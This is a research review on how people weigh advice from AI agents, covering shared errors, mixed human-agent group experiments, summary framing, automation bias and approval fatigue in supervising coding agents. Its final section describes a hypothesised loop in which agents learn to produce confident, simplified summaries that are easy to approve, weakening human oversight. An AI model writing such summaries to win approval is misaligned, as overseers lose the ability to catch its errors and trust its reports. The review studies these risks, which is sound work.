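If people treat agreement as evidence, they need to know how strong that evidence is when advisers share only some of their errors. Suppose three advisers, each right 70% of the time, run on the same model. On half the questions they give one shared answer, and on the other half they answer independently.

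All three advisers are then right on 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7³ = 52% of questions and all three are wrong on 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3³ = 16%. A unanimous vote is therefore right only 76% of the time, barely better than a single adviser's 70% and far below the 93% that fully independent errors would give. Most of the unanimous votes come from the half of the questions that the advisers do not answer independently, where the second and third answers add no information.

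Too little disagreement among AI advisers can be a warning sign. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often independent advisers would visibly split, which they define as at least two votes on each side. With twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, yet the panel splits on about 61% of questions. If a panel splits much less often than independent advisers of the same accuracy would, and easy questions don't explain the difference, its members probably share errors. A user who trusts united panels more than split ones could therefore prefer the panel with more shared errors.

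*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) is the closest test of whether people discount such agreement. Participants received advice from an AI system that handled two modalities (kinds of input, such as text and images), and some saw the separate output for each modality. Both outputs came from the same model, and their agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. Participants still followed the AI more often when the outputs agreed, and they caught fewer of its errors.

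This suggests that people don't discount agreement by default. The two outputs may have looked like separate sources, so the result doesn't show what people would do if they knew where the answers came from. Even telling them might not make them discount the agreement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an earlier experiment in which people treated dependent sources as independent confirmation even after being told that only independent support should count. Sasahara and colleagues cite another in which both individuals and small groups often made the same mistake with correlated signals.

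Some of Lee and Lee's participants grew suspicious when agents sounded repetitive or scripted. But they were reacting to style, and copies of one model can easily sound different if they are told to adopt different personalities. A direct test would show all participants the same three matching answers, but tell half that the answers came from one model and half that they came from three unrelated models. Tsuchiya and Baba, Song and colleagues, and Lee and Lee did not make this comparison.

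## Experiments with groups made up of people and AI agents

When people and agents are peers in a group, the result depends on how many agents there are and on whether the task rewards or penalises members for choosing alike.

Researchers were adding programs to human groups before language models became common. *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2017 experiment in which Shirado and Christakis helped groups of people reach consensus by adding simple bots that behaved a little randomly. The randomness helped because a group can get stuck in an arrangement that no member can improve alone, and an occasional odd move can free it. Agents that run on one language model, however, tend to be predictable, since they start out alike and change little.

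### A game of matching descriptions

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had groups of 24 players describe the same tangram 40 times. A tangram is an abstract figure made of flat geometric pieces, and people could see several different things in this one. In each round, the software paired the players at random, and each wrote one English sentence about the figure without seeing their partner's. Partners then saw each other's sentences and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. The human players came from Chinese universities and earned up to 2 yuan for a close match or lost up to 1 yuan for a poor one. They knew that a partner might be an AI agent, but not how many agents were playing, if any.

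Suppose one player writes "a rabbit sitting down" and her partner writes "a large triangle above a small square". Both get a poor score. In the next round, she can describe a rabbit again or switch to describing triangles. The better choice is whichever description her next partner uses, since neither is correct in itself.

The researchers varied the number of agents, which ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that can process images. They measured consensus as the average similarity between all players' final descriptions, with 1 meaning that everyone wrote the same sentence. The values in the table's second column are calculated from the group sizes, and those marked "about" are calculated from the percentages Chen and colleagues report.

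| Agents among 24 players | Chance that a person's next partner is an agent | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.695 |
| 3 (12.5%) | 13% | about 0.75 |
| 8 (33.3%) | 35% | 0.534 |
| 12 (50%) | 52% | about 0.59 |
| 18 (75%) | 78% | 0.725 |

Consensus was slightly stronger with three agents than with none, much weaker with eight or twelve, and strong again with eighteen. Part of this pattern comes from the mix of pairs being averaged. A group of 24 has 276 pairs. With twelve agents, 144 of those pairs join a person and an agent, so the average would fall even if people agreed with each other and agents agreed with each other. With eighteen agents, 153 pairs consist of two agents, which describe the figure similarly from the start, so consensus could recover without people changing their descriptions much.

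Chen and colleagues also measured how far each player had moved towards the other side's opening descriptions by the end. In the groups with eight or more agents, people moved significantly further towards the agents than the agents moved towards them. With three agents, the agents seemed to move further, but three are too few for a reliable comparison.

The wording shifted too. The researchers checked who had used the words from each of the last five rounds when those words were new. They adjusted the result for group size, so 50% means that people and agents contributed in proportion to their numbers. With eight agents, the agents' score was 60.7%. Because of the adjustment, this is not a raw share of the final words, although the paper describes it as one. For a typical word, it would mean that agents accounted for about 44% of the early uses while making up 33% of the group.

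A similar score for ideas, based on clusters of descriptions with related meanings, reached 100% for the agents when they held eighteen seats. The group with three agents ended up using words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with eighteen used "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". On a scale from 0 to 1, the use of real-world likenesses fell from 0.80 to 0.05. Another language model gave these ratings, but the word lists are consistent with them.

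### Resistance to AI partners

After the game, people reread nine of their own rounds. For each round, they guessed whether their partner was a human or an AI and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's description. They rated descriptions about 0.46 points lower on a five-point scale when they thought the partner was an AI, after the researchers controlled for the description's length and its similarity to the person's own description and to the group's.

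Chen and colleagues describe people as resisting conformity pressure at first and then giving in, but their evidence compares groups with few and many agents, not early and late rounds. The reluctance disappeared, and even reversed, in the group with eighteen agents, but that group included only six people. People may also have guessed that an AI wrote a description because they disliked it, rather than the reverse. Participants in groups with more agents reported less agreement with the final description, so some were probably matching a phrase just for the score.

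The researchers changed the agents' instructions in groups with eight agents to find out what gave the agents their influence. When they told agents to reuse their partners' wording, consensus did not change significantly, but the agents' influence on ideas, relative to their influence on words, fell by 43%. When they told agents to keep their own wording, that relative influence more than doubled and consensus fell by another 9.6%. In the all-agent simulations by De Marzo and colleagues, enough stubborn members could get everyone else to agree with them. In this experiment, agents told to keep their own wording made agreement harder to reach, perhaps because many of the other members were people.

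Replacing the agents' model with a smaller one, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, raised consensus from 0.534 to 0.725, higher than in the group without agents. The researchers suggest that the weaker agents could not keep their wording consistent, which left people free to converge among themselves. That explanation does not fit well with the consensus measure, which also counts the agents' descriptions, so agents whose wording kept changing should have lowered it.

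Judging by the numbers of participants, the researchers ran only one group per condition. Their significance tests compare the members of one group with those of another, but members of the same group share a history. In Music Lab, identical starting conditions still led to different charts, and a second group with eight agents might likewise have reached a stronger consensus than the first. The three-stage pattern is plausible, but the percentages at which one stage gives way to the next are not yet reliable.

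### A game of avoiding the crowd

In the description game, players gain by doing what others do. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, studied a game in which they lose by it. Every morning, N commuters choose between two identical roads. If n of them take the same road, each of those n has a travel time of:

20 + 80 × n/N minutes

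An even split gives everyone 60 minutes, and a road that nearly everyone takes needs almost 100. If p is the share of commuters on one of the roads, the average over all commuters is:

60 + 160 × (p − ½)² minutes

The researchers first ran the game with 50 agents based on GPT-5.4 mini, with reasoning turned off. Each agent saw which road it had taken on each of the past five days and how long each trip had lasted. In some conditions, it also saw a daily traffic message. The longest message named the road that had been less crowded the day before and warned that it might become congested because many drivers would probably see this and switch to it.

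| Daily message | Average travel time | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Almost every agent changed roads each morning |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes | The crowd still swung between the roads, but less |
| Name of the less crowded road | 64 minutes | Close to an even split |
| Name of the road and the warning | 95 minutes | About 96% of agents used the same road |

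The reasons agents gave suggest that, with the warning, they stayed on the crowded road because they expected everyone else to leave it. When 47 agents took the crowded road and 3 took the other, the trip on the crowded road took 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would have needed 26.4 minutes. Few switched, and those that did usually went back the next morning. This pattern lasted for all 100 rounds of an extended run.

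The agents herded without conforming, because each one tried to avoid the others but all 50 predicted the others' behaviour in the same way. Making the agents respond differently from one another helped. In groups of 20, giving the warning to five agents and yesterday's travel times to the rest cut the average travel time from 71 to 65 minutes, because the warned agents avoided the road that the others favoured. Warning 15 agents raised it to 80 minutes.

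The effect was weaker in other models. The warning made agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash less likely to take the recommended road, but it added only about three and five minutes, respectively, and these agents never settled on one road. Agents based on GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes with reasoning turned on and 91.5 without it.

Reasoning did not help every model. At the default reasoning setting, agents running the newer GPT-6 Luna crowded onto one road even without the warning, and their trips averaged 92.4 minutes with the tip alone and 89.5 with the warning. In the Music Lab simulation, by contrast, reasoning models had stayed closer to their independent choices. More reasoning may lead similar agents to the same wrong guess when each has to predict what the others will do.

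### People and agents on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues then recruited 240 people online in twelve groups of 20 to play 40 rounds for a bonus that depended on their travel times. Six groups saw yesterday's travel times and six saw the tip with the warning. Average travel times were 62.0 and 61.8 minutes, respectively, almost exactly what random choices would give. Yet most people were not choosing at random. Some regularly took the recommended road and others regularly avoided it, and the two habits offset each other.

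Another 240 people played in 24 mixed groups of 20 players, each with five, ten or fifteen agents. All these groups saw the tip and the warning. People knew that some players were AI but not which or how many, and the agents were not told that people were playing. The table's first and last rows come from the separate all-human and all-agent groups that saw the same message.

| Agents among 20 players | People's travel time | Agents' travel time | Everyone's travel time | People taking the recommended road |
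|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 min | – | 61.8 min | 51% |
| 5 | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 61.3 min | 65% |
| 10 | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 61.9 min | 83% |
| 15 | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 71.0 min | 91% |
| 20 | – | 96 min | 96 min | – |

If fifteen agents all take one road, the group's average trip is shortest when the five people all take the other. The agents then need 80 minutes and the people need 40, for an average of 70. The real groups came close to this. People could get there without understanding the agents, by keeping a road after a fast trip and leaving it after a slow one, and they mostly did this. Their guesses about the share of AI players averaged 63%, 67% and 69% when the true shares were 25%, 50% and 75%, respectively.

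With ten agents, the average travel time for the whole group was almost the same as in an all-human group, but this average hid the fact that agents took about nine minutes longer than people. If the agents had been driving for clients, those clients would have lost time by delegating. With fifteen agents, a mixed group could have avoided this only if the agents had changed their behaviour.

Ezaki and colleagues limit their claims about what the share of agents caused. They filled the groups that needed more people first, so the number of agents in a participant's group depended partly on when that person arrived. They also approved some replacement sessions after seeing early results. Uneven use of the roads increased with the number of agents in all eight sets of three groups, a result with a p-value of 0.004 if the sets were independent. But some sets shared recruitment periods, and when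 the researchers treated those sets as linked, the p-value rose to 0.06 or 0.25, depending on how they linked them. These were the lowest values possible with so few independent units.

The all-human and all-agent groups also played at other times and under different incentives, so the first and last rows are only rough reference points. The agents' prompts included an instruction to consider how others might react, which may have encouraged them to second-guess the tip. These objections apply less to the change within sessions. In groups with fifteen agents, the share of people taking the recommended road rose from 62% in the first few rounds to 95% in the last ten.

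### When following others pays

In both games, agents started from nearly the same position and adjusted less than people did. In the description game, this gave people a fixed point to converge on. A person among eighteen agents meets an agent in 78% of rounds, so she earns more by writing about triangles, even if she sees a rabbit. In the road game, the same uniformity left one road almost empty. A person who joined fifteen agents on the crowded road would need at least 84 minutes, compared with at most 40 on the other road.

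Real decisions can have either structure. If twenty companies use the same screening agent and all make an offer to its top candidate, at least nineteen will be turned down, and a recruiter who looks further down the list may do better. This resembles the road game. If the companies are instead choosing a common format for references, each gains by using the same format as the rest, and which format they use matters less.

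The hiring committee's vote differs from both games because the external candidate does not become better or worse for the job when more members vote for her. Following others helps a voter only if they know something the voter does not, as in the cascade models. Findings from the two games therefore give little evidence about whether the head of department should have followed the agents. They do help explain what happens if the committee values a unanimous vote for its own sake, because the head would then be playing a matching game as well as choosing a candidate.

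### Opinions and stories on a grid

Two other experiments arranged people and agents in a five-by-five grid and had each participant revise a text from a neighbouring position. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) started with short statements for and against the claim that red meat causes cancer and cardiovascular disease. Each participant read three to five nearby statements, picked the one the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it to reflect the group's views. New participants then did the same with the revised statements, until the statement at every position had changed eight times. In the hybrid network, half the participants were people and half were Grok-4-Fast agents.

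Another model classified each statement as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1). The researchers measured polarization as the variance of these numbers, which is 0 if all statements fall in the same class and 1 if they split evenly between positive and negative. Final polarization was 0.20 in the hybrid network, 0.45 in the human network and 0.36 on average in the networks of agents.

The hybrid and human networks each ran only once, while the networks of agents ran 21 times. The effect size that Gaubert and colleagues report elsewhere implies that single agent runs typically differed from their average by about 0.3. If human and hybrid networks vary as much, a gap of 0.25 between one run of each could easily be chance, so the researchers call the results preliminary.

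The instructions also asked participants to conform. When the researchers told agents to give their own opinion instead of the group's likely view, average polarization in the all-agent networks ended at 0.57. Low polarization therefore partly reflected participants following instructions. It also doesn't show that the group reached a sound view of red meat. Negative statements disappeared from the hybrid network, but nobody scored the remaining statements for accuracy.

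Shiiku and colleagues used a similar grid for fiction. Every position started with the same short story about a man who cannot find his key because his cat is playing with it. Over 25 steps, participants chose a neighbour's version and elaborated on it creatively. The researchers compared networks of people, of GPT-4o agents, and of both. They describe the mixed network as half human, but their counts of 254 people and 996 model calls imply that people wrote about 41% of its stories.

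Agents working without people soon dropped John and drifted towards stories about the cosmos, and their stories became slightly more alike over time. People kept John, the cat and the key. The mixed network's stories became more varied over time and ended up the most diverse of the three. The researchers attribute this to people preserving parts of the plot while agents introduced new ones.

The mixed network ended with the most diverse stories but scored lowest for creativity. Human raters, who did not know who had written each story, gave it an average of 2.3 out of 5, compared with 2.5 for the network of people and 3.6 for the network of agents. The participant numbers again imply only one network of each kind. In Gaubert and colleagues' experiment, the mixed network ended with the least diversity. The difference in instructions probably matters, since the instructions here called for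 creativity and theirs called for what the group would accept. Neither result supports a general claim that adding agents makes a group more or less uniform.

### Discussions with hidden and disclosed agents

People can discount an agent's view only if they know it comes from an agent. Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, ran text chats in groups of three without telling the 905 human participants that some members might be AI. Some groups had three people, and others included one or two agents, which the researchers instructed to be either supportive or contrarian. Members appeared as Kevin, Stuart or Bob. Each person did a task alone, discussed it with the group for ten minutes and then did it again alone.

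When asked afterwards, people identified 31% of the AI members as AI but also mistook 28% of the human members for AI, so they could barely tell the two apart. A single contrarian agent still lowered psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up without being penalised, by 0.67 standard deviations compared with all-human groups. It also lowered outside raters' scores for discussion quality by 0.86, while a single supportive agent raised them by 0.59.

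In one task, people ranked salvaged items by their usefulness after a plane crash in winter, and the researchers compared the rankings with an expert solution. People who had talked to one other person and a contrarian agent improved by about 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups, even though their discussions were worse. People who had talked to two supportive agents improved by 0.62 standard deviations more than those in all-human groups. Open disagreement might have made people reconsider their rankings, but it would not explain the improvement with supportive agents. The exercise dates from 1987, so the agents may have learned good answers from their training data. The scores are for rankings that individuals made after the discussion, since the groups made no joint decision.

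Disclosing that an agent is an AI can reduce its influence. The 2026 paper *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* describes 24 Korean groups, each with three senior members and one junior member, that made two company decisions. In some groups, an AI system posted objections to the emerging majority view. In others, it passed on the junior member's messages, and the rest had no AI. Across all conditions, 80% of final decisions matched what the seniors wanted. The seniors discounted the AI's messages because they did not come from a human, even when the messages carried the junior member's own opinion.

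Agents can change what a group talks about even when people are told they are AI. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), groups of four or five people discussed the use of AI in healthcare while a bot added arguments that nobody had raised. The range of arguments grew even when the bot was labeled as AI. A wider range could improve decisions, but only if people take the new arguments seriously, which the Korean seniors did not do.

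### Decision quality

A committee can also fail because its members never share what they know. In the hiring example, the head of department has interviewed the candidates, while the three agents have read the same two files. Psychologists study this problem with "hidden profile" tasks, in which every member knows some of the facts, only one member knows each of the others, and the group can identify the best option only by pooling them. Decades of research show that groups tend to discuss the facts that everyone has. Three agents with identical files might strengthen this tendency by raising the same points three times.

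*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) and *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) draw on the hidden profile research, but in both the language model is a facilitator, which guides the discussion instead of taking part as a member and arguing for an option. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), an agent joined a discussion as a member alongside several people, and each had preferences that the others could not see. Because they held preferences rather than evidence about which option was better, the design can show whose wishes prevailed but not whether the group missed a better option.

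In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had judges read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite claims about a scientific or technological topic, one of them true. Before the debate, about half the judges held a false belief about the topic. With a weighted vote, the accuracy of human panels rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. No method of voting or deliberating significantly improved the accuracy of panels of language models, even with more judges.

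Carro and colleagues also had people and models deliberate together, but their main findings concern panels made up only of people or only of models. When the judges in these panels were similar, a minority with the right answer gave way more often than a minority with the wrong answer, even though the judges who were right had been more confident. In diverse panels, the minority with the wrong answer gave way more often. In a mixed committee, an agent that correctly disagrees with two copies of itself may therefore be the first to change its vote.

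*Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that people can make better decisions by following machines. The 1,155 participants moved through networks of linked nodes, and each move changed their score by between −50 and +400 points. The best strategy was to accept losses early to reach the most valuable links later. People rarely find this strategy because they tend to avoid such losses.

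The researchers created 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machines that had practised on 1,000 networks. The machines were reinforcement learning programs, which improve by trial and error, not language models. From the second generation on, all players were human. Each saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and copied that player's moves before playing alone. Participants knew that a player could be a machine but not which ones were.

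In the all-human populations, one person out of 600 discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In the mixed populations, 90% of the first learners chose to copy a machine. People in nine of these 15 populations still used the strategy in the last generation, long after the machines had gone, and many could explain it in their own words. Because the experiment had 15 populations of each kind, its result is much less likely to come from chance events in one group than the results from the description game or the grids.

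Copying worked here because the scores showed whom to copy. When the researchers simulated the same process with learners who copied someone at random, the machines' advantage did not last. The scores also came from the task itself and did not depend on how many others had adopted the strategy. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) describes models where members instead update on one another's opinions. In these models, connected groups reliably reach consensus, but the consensus tracks the truth only if no small group of members has too much influence. Three agents that share a language model can amount to one very influential member. The hiring committee has no score to check the agents against on the day of the vote, and it may never learn how the internal candidate would have done.

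## Experiments on framing, presentation and human oversight

The head of department has no score to check the agents against, so she must judge their work by what the software shows her. When the agents decide among themselves and she only accepts, questions or rejects the result, she will usually read a summary, because the agents would save her little time if she read everything they had read.

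### From the agents' discussion to the approval screen

Suppose two of the three agents favour the external candidate. The third favours the internal one, because the external candidate has never managed a team, but it switches after seeing the other two answers. A program then summarises the discussion for the head of department. The line "External candidate recommended by 3 of 3 agents, probability of success 82%" appears at the top of the screen, followed by a paragraph of reasons with links to sources, an "approve" option that the software has already selected, and then the candidates' files.

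The program could have written "probability of failure 18%" instead. If that wording changed her decision, the change would be a framing effect, because both versions describe the same facts. Other features of the screen could cause presentation bias, a change in choice due to the order, prominence, number or format of what someone sees. The recommendation comes before the files, the count makes three agents look like three opinions, and the links make the reasons look well supported. The screen also omits the third agent's doubt. This omission is harder to undo than a frame, because she can convert 18% back into 82% but cannot recover a doubt she was never told about.

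*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss problems that the software did not flag. A person reviewing candidates with agents' help makes an error of commission if she approves the wrong candidate because the agents recommended him, and an error of omission if she overlooks a false qualification because the agents never mentioned it.

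### Gain and loss wording

Tversky and Kahneman published the classic demonstration of framing in 1981. People choose between two responses to a deadly disease, and most choose the safe option when the outcomes are described as lives saved, but the gamble when the same outcomes are described as lives lost.

Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, looked for a similar effect in hiring. He had 750 online participants act as recruiters. Each saw the grades and work experience of 15 business school graduates, along with an AI estimate, and decided whom to invite for an interview. Some participants saw the estimate as a probability of success, some as a probability of failure, and the rest saw both figures. The wording did not significantly change how often they agreed with the AI.

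Sánchez Olszewski suggests that the other details about the candidates distracted participants from the wording. But his measure of agreement may also have hidden an effect. Participants counted as agreeing with the AI if they invited a candidate with at least a 50% chance of success or turned down one with a lower chance. If the word "success" made people more willing to invite everyone, agreement would have risen for strong candidates and fallen for weak ones, and the two changes could have partly cancelled out. Agreement also does not show whether people caught the AI's mistakes.

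An earlier experiment did find that framing had an effect, though on effort. Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023), in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, analysed data from 397 people who turned two dials to find the setting with the highest score. They searched twice alone and then twice with an AI helper, a simple search algorithm that controlled one of the dials. Half the participants were trying to gain points and half were trying to lose as few as possible. With the helper, the loss group tried 20 fewer settings on average than they had alone, and the gain group 6 fewer. The loss group's results fell by roughly 5%, while the gain group's hardly changed.

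Half the participants also saw the best possible score as an anchor, a reference value that can pull people's judgments towards it. They cut their effort by only 6 settings, compared with 19 for the others, but their results fell by about as much as the others' did.

Everyone worked alone first, so tiredness may explain part of the drop in effort. The loss group had also tried more settings than the gain group when working alone, which left it more room to cut back. The frame applied to the participants' own pay, not to anything the AI recommended. Neither experiment gives much reason to think that replacing "success" with "failure" would change the head of department's decision if she also reads the files.

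A summary may have more influence through what it emphasises. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search results with AI summaries that stressed either benefits or harms. The summaries shifted people's attitudes, intentions and support for policies. This is framing in a looser sense, because the two versions contain different facts.

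### The order of the summary and the evidence

The evidence that order matters is clearer. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 people in the US about buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. For each product, participants read the seller's description, then an AI summary of customer reviews and four of the reviews themselves, in either order. They rated the product on a five-point scale after each step. Each summary had a positive and a negative version, so it sometimes contradicted the reviews.

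The researchers estimated that a summary moved ratings about 0.9 points in its own direction when it came before the reviews, and about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence whether they came first or second. When the two conflicted, participants leaned towards the reviews, so people who read the reviews after a misleading summary could still correct their first impression.

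Negative summaries had more influence than positive ones. When the summary came first, a negative one lowered ratings by about 1.5 points, while a positive one raised them by about 0.3. Participants had just read the seller's own description, so a favourable summary may have added little to what they already thought.

Participants also underestimated how much the summaries influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 16% of cases, but it moved their ratings more than the reviews did in 27% to 28%. The head of department may therefore sincerely report that she relied on the files even if the summary influenced her more.

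Wang and colleagues measured opinions about hypothetical purchases, so their results do not show whether order made anyone less accurate. Their participants came closest to catching an AI error when they sided with reviews that contradicted the summary, but the experiment showed everyone those reviews, whereas the head of department has to scroll down to the files. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people who see an AI summary of search results are less likely to click on the links. Xu and colleagues found that summaries at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than summaries in the middle.

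*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a medical trial in which Everett and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to use AI as a first or a second opinion on questions with right answers. Both arrangements led to better diagnoses than conventional resources did. An early AI opinion may therefore make people more accurate on average even if it anchors them, provided that the AI is usually right.

### Stated confidence and citations

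A stated probability can help an overseer decide when to trust a recommendation. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people's trust matched a model's reliability better when they saw its confidence score. The score helps only if it is sound. If the software derived a score of 82% from the agreement of three agents that share many of their errors, that score would be too high.

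Citations also signal that an answer is well founded, and Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested them more directly in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In the study, 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 questions, first alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer with its sources and judging whether each source supported that answer. The system ran on Llama 4 Scout and searched medical texts for its sources.

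The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. How they used the advice depended strongly on whether they thought the sources supported it:

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, physician wrong at first: switched to the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
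| AI wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The AI was right more often when its sources seemed to support it, so apparent support was a useful signal overall. But when the AI was wrong, physicians who thought its sources supported it usually gave up their own correct answer.

The experiment does not prove that the citations caused this. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign good or bad sources, and the bottom row contains only 48 decisions. Physicians who already believed the answer may have read its sources more generously, even though they were told to judge support separately from correctness. Some questions may also have had both a tempting wrong answer and a text that seemed to confirm it.

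Explanations do not reliably prevent overreliance on AI. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase overreliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the exact line of a CV might therefore help the head of department more than a well-written paragraph about leadership potential.

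### Counts of agreement and missing dissent

A tally of agreement, such as "3 of 3", may itself influence the person who sees it. In *Narratives and Perspectives*, Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) had 144 people read simulated online discussions about political topics. Participants conformed more to the majority when they saw the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed than when they saw only the comments.

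Govers and colleagues also tested written summaries of the discussions, which made polarised discussions look balanced and reduced opinion change. A count can therefore distort a discussion by drawing attention to the majority, while a written summary can distort it by hiding how deep the disagreement was. The participants were judging political opinions from ordinary commenters, so the experiment did not test whether a count of agents makes people miss an agent's error.

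A summary can distort its source without anyone intending it. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared AI summaries of news interviews and Amazon reviews with the original texts. Most of the models changed the framing, for example from neutral to negative, in 14.5% to 16% of summaries, and the small model Phi-3-mini did so in 34.5%. These models are old, and newer ones may do better. But if a summary of the agents' discussion turned "two for, one with serious doubts" into "broad support", the head of department would have no reason to look further.

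Summaries can also affect how people explain their views. In two experiments on simulated social media, *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement* (Heseltine, Bail and colleagues, 2026) found that people who saw an AI summary wrote comments closer to it in meaning. The comments were also of higher quality, so this similarity is not necessarily bad. In an approval process, though, it would make the record harder to interpret. If the head of department justifies her decision with the summary's reasons, a later reader may take her justification for a second, independent assessment.

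Dissent made people less likely to follow the majority in Tsuchiya and Baba's AI panels, but the researchers did not control which cases had a dissenter. To measure the effect of omitting dissent, researchers would have to show a disagreement to one group and hide it from another.

### Automation bias among professionals

Much of the research on automation bias used participants with no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence in four others. In all four, experts did tasks that matched their own work. Other such studies did find the bias, but the evidence was much weaker than in studies where online workers judged, for example, whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts may be less prone to the bias because they know more, or because they try harder than people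 who earn more by finishing quickly.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples was above 25%, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they replaced a correct judgment with the AI's wrong one. In another 29, the advice corrected their mistake. Under time pressure, the rate of these switches to a wrong answer stayed at about 7%. Time pressure seemed to make the errors larger, but the researchers had too little data for a significance test.

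The 7% figure may overstate the experts' resistance to wrong advice, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. By the same measure, Chanda and colleagues' physicians gave way in only 2% of decisions (17 of 736). But when they had been right and the AI was wrong, they gave way in 35% of cases (17 of 48). A rate of automation bias therefore means little without the number of cases in which someone who was right received wrong advice.

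Overseers who reject more recommendations are not necessarily better at oversight, because professionals also reject good advice. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians ignored correct answers in 36% of the cases where they themselves had been wrong. *AI Consilium* describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 performed strongly alone.

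### Approving one action after another

People who supervise coding agents may face hundreds of decisions a day, as the agents ask for permission to run commands or change files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, uses the term "approval fatigue" for the way people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

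A high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless, because most commands are probably harmless. The company's experiment with planted errors provides better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it.

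Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain this drop. Part of it could also be due to a change in who was being measured, if testers who approved without reading got through more requests and so made up a larger share of those who reached the fiftieth.

The testers worked in a test environment where none of their own projects were at risk, so developers might be more careful with their own code. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing many of the requests in its product with an automatic check. Even so, people who miss more than four in five clearly dangerous commands are probably not reviewing them carefully.

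Users reject larger proposals more often, turning down 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Many may reject a plan because they want something else, not because they have spotted a danger, but they must at least have considered the plan. A hiring recommendation is more like a plan than like one request in a long series, unless the head of department has to approve hundreds of screening decisions in a row.

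There is less direct evidence about the preselected "approve" option than about any other feature on her screen. Madrian and Shea's work on inertia in retirement saving, which Gurney and colleagues mention, is a reason to expect some effect. But neither that work nor Anthropic's experiment compared a preselected approval with an open choice between approving and rejecting an agent's proposal.

### The case that oversight degrades the overseer

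Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", which they see as a deeper problem than a lapse in attention.

Someone who uses an agent also has to supervise it, but its plans, actions and messages appear faster than she can review them, so she copes by approving things without close inspection. Because the agent now does much of her work, she also gets less practice and gradually loses the skill she needs to notice an unusual mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails.

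Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers may treat approval as a sign of success and train their systems to get more of it. The agents could then learn to produce confident, simplified summaries that are easy to approve, which would weaken oversight further.

The paper contains no new experiment, and the evidence is better for some steps than for others. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on automation bias, anchoring and people's preference for AI systems that agree with them. Anthropic's separately published results with planted commands are consistent with their claim about fatigue. For the loss of skill, they rely on research into automation and other uses of AI, and on developers' accounts of their own work. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it did not test whether supervising agents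 makes people worse at supervising them. They present the feedback loop as a possibility, not as an observed effect.

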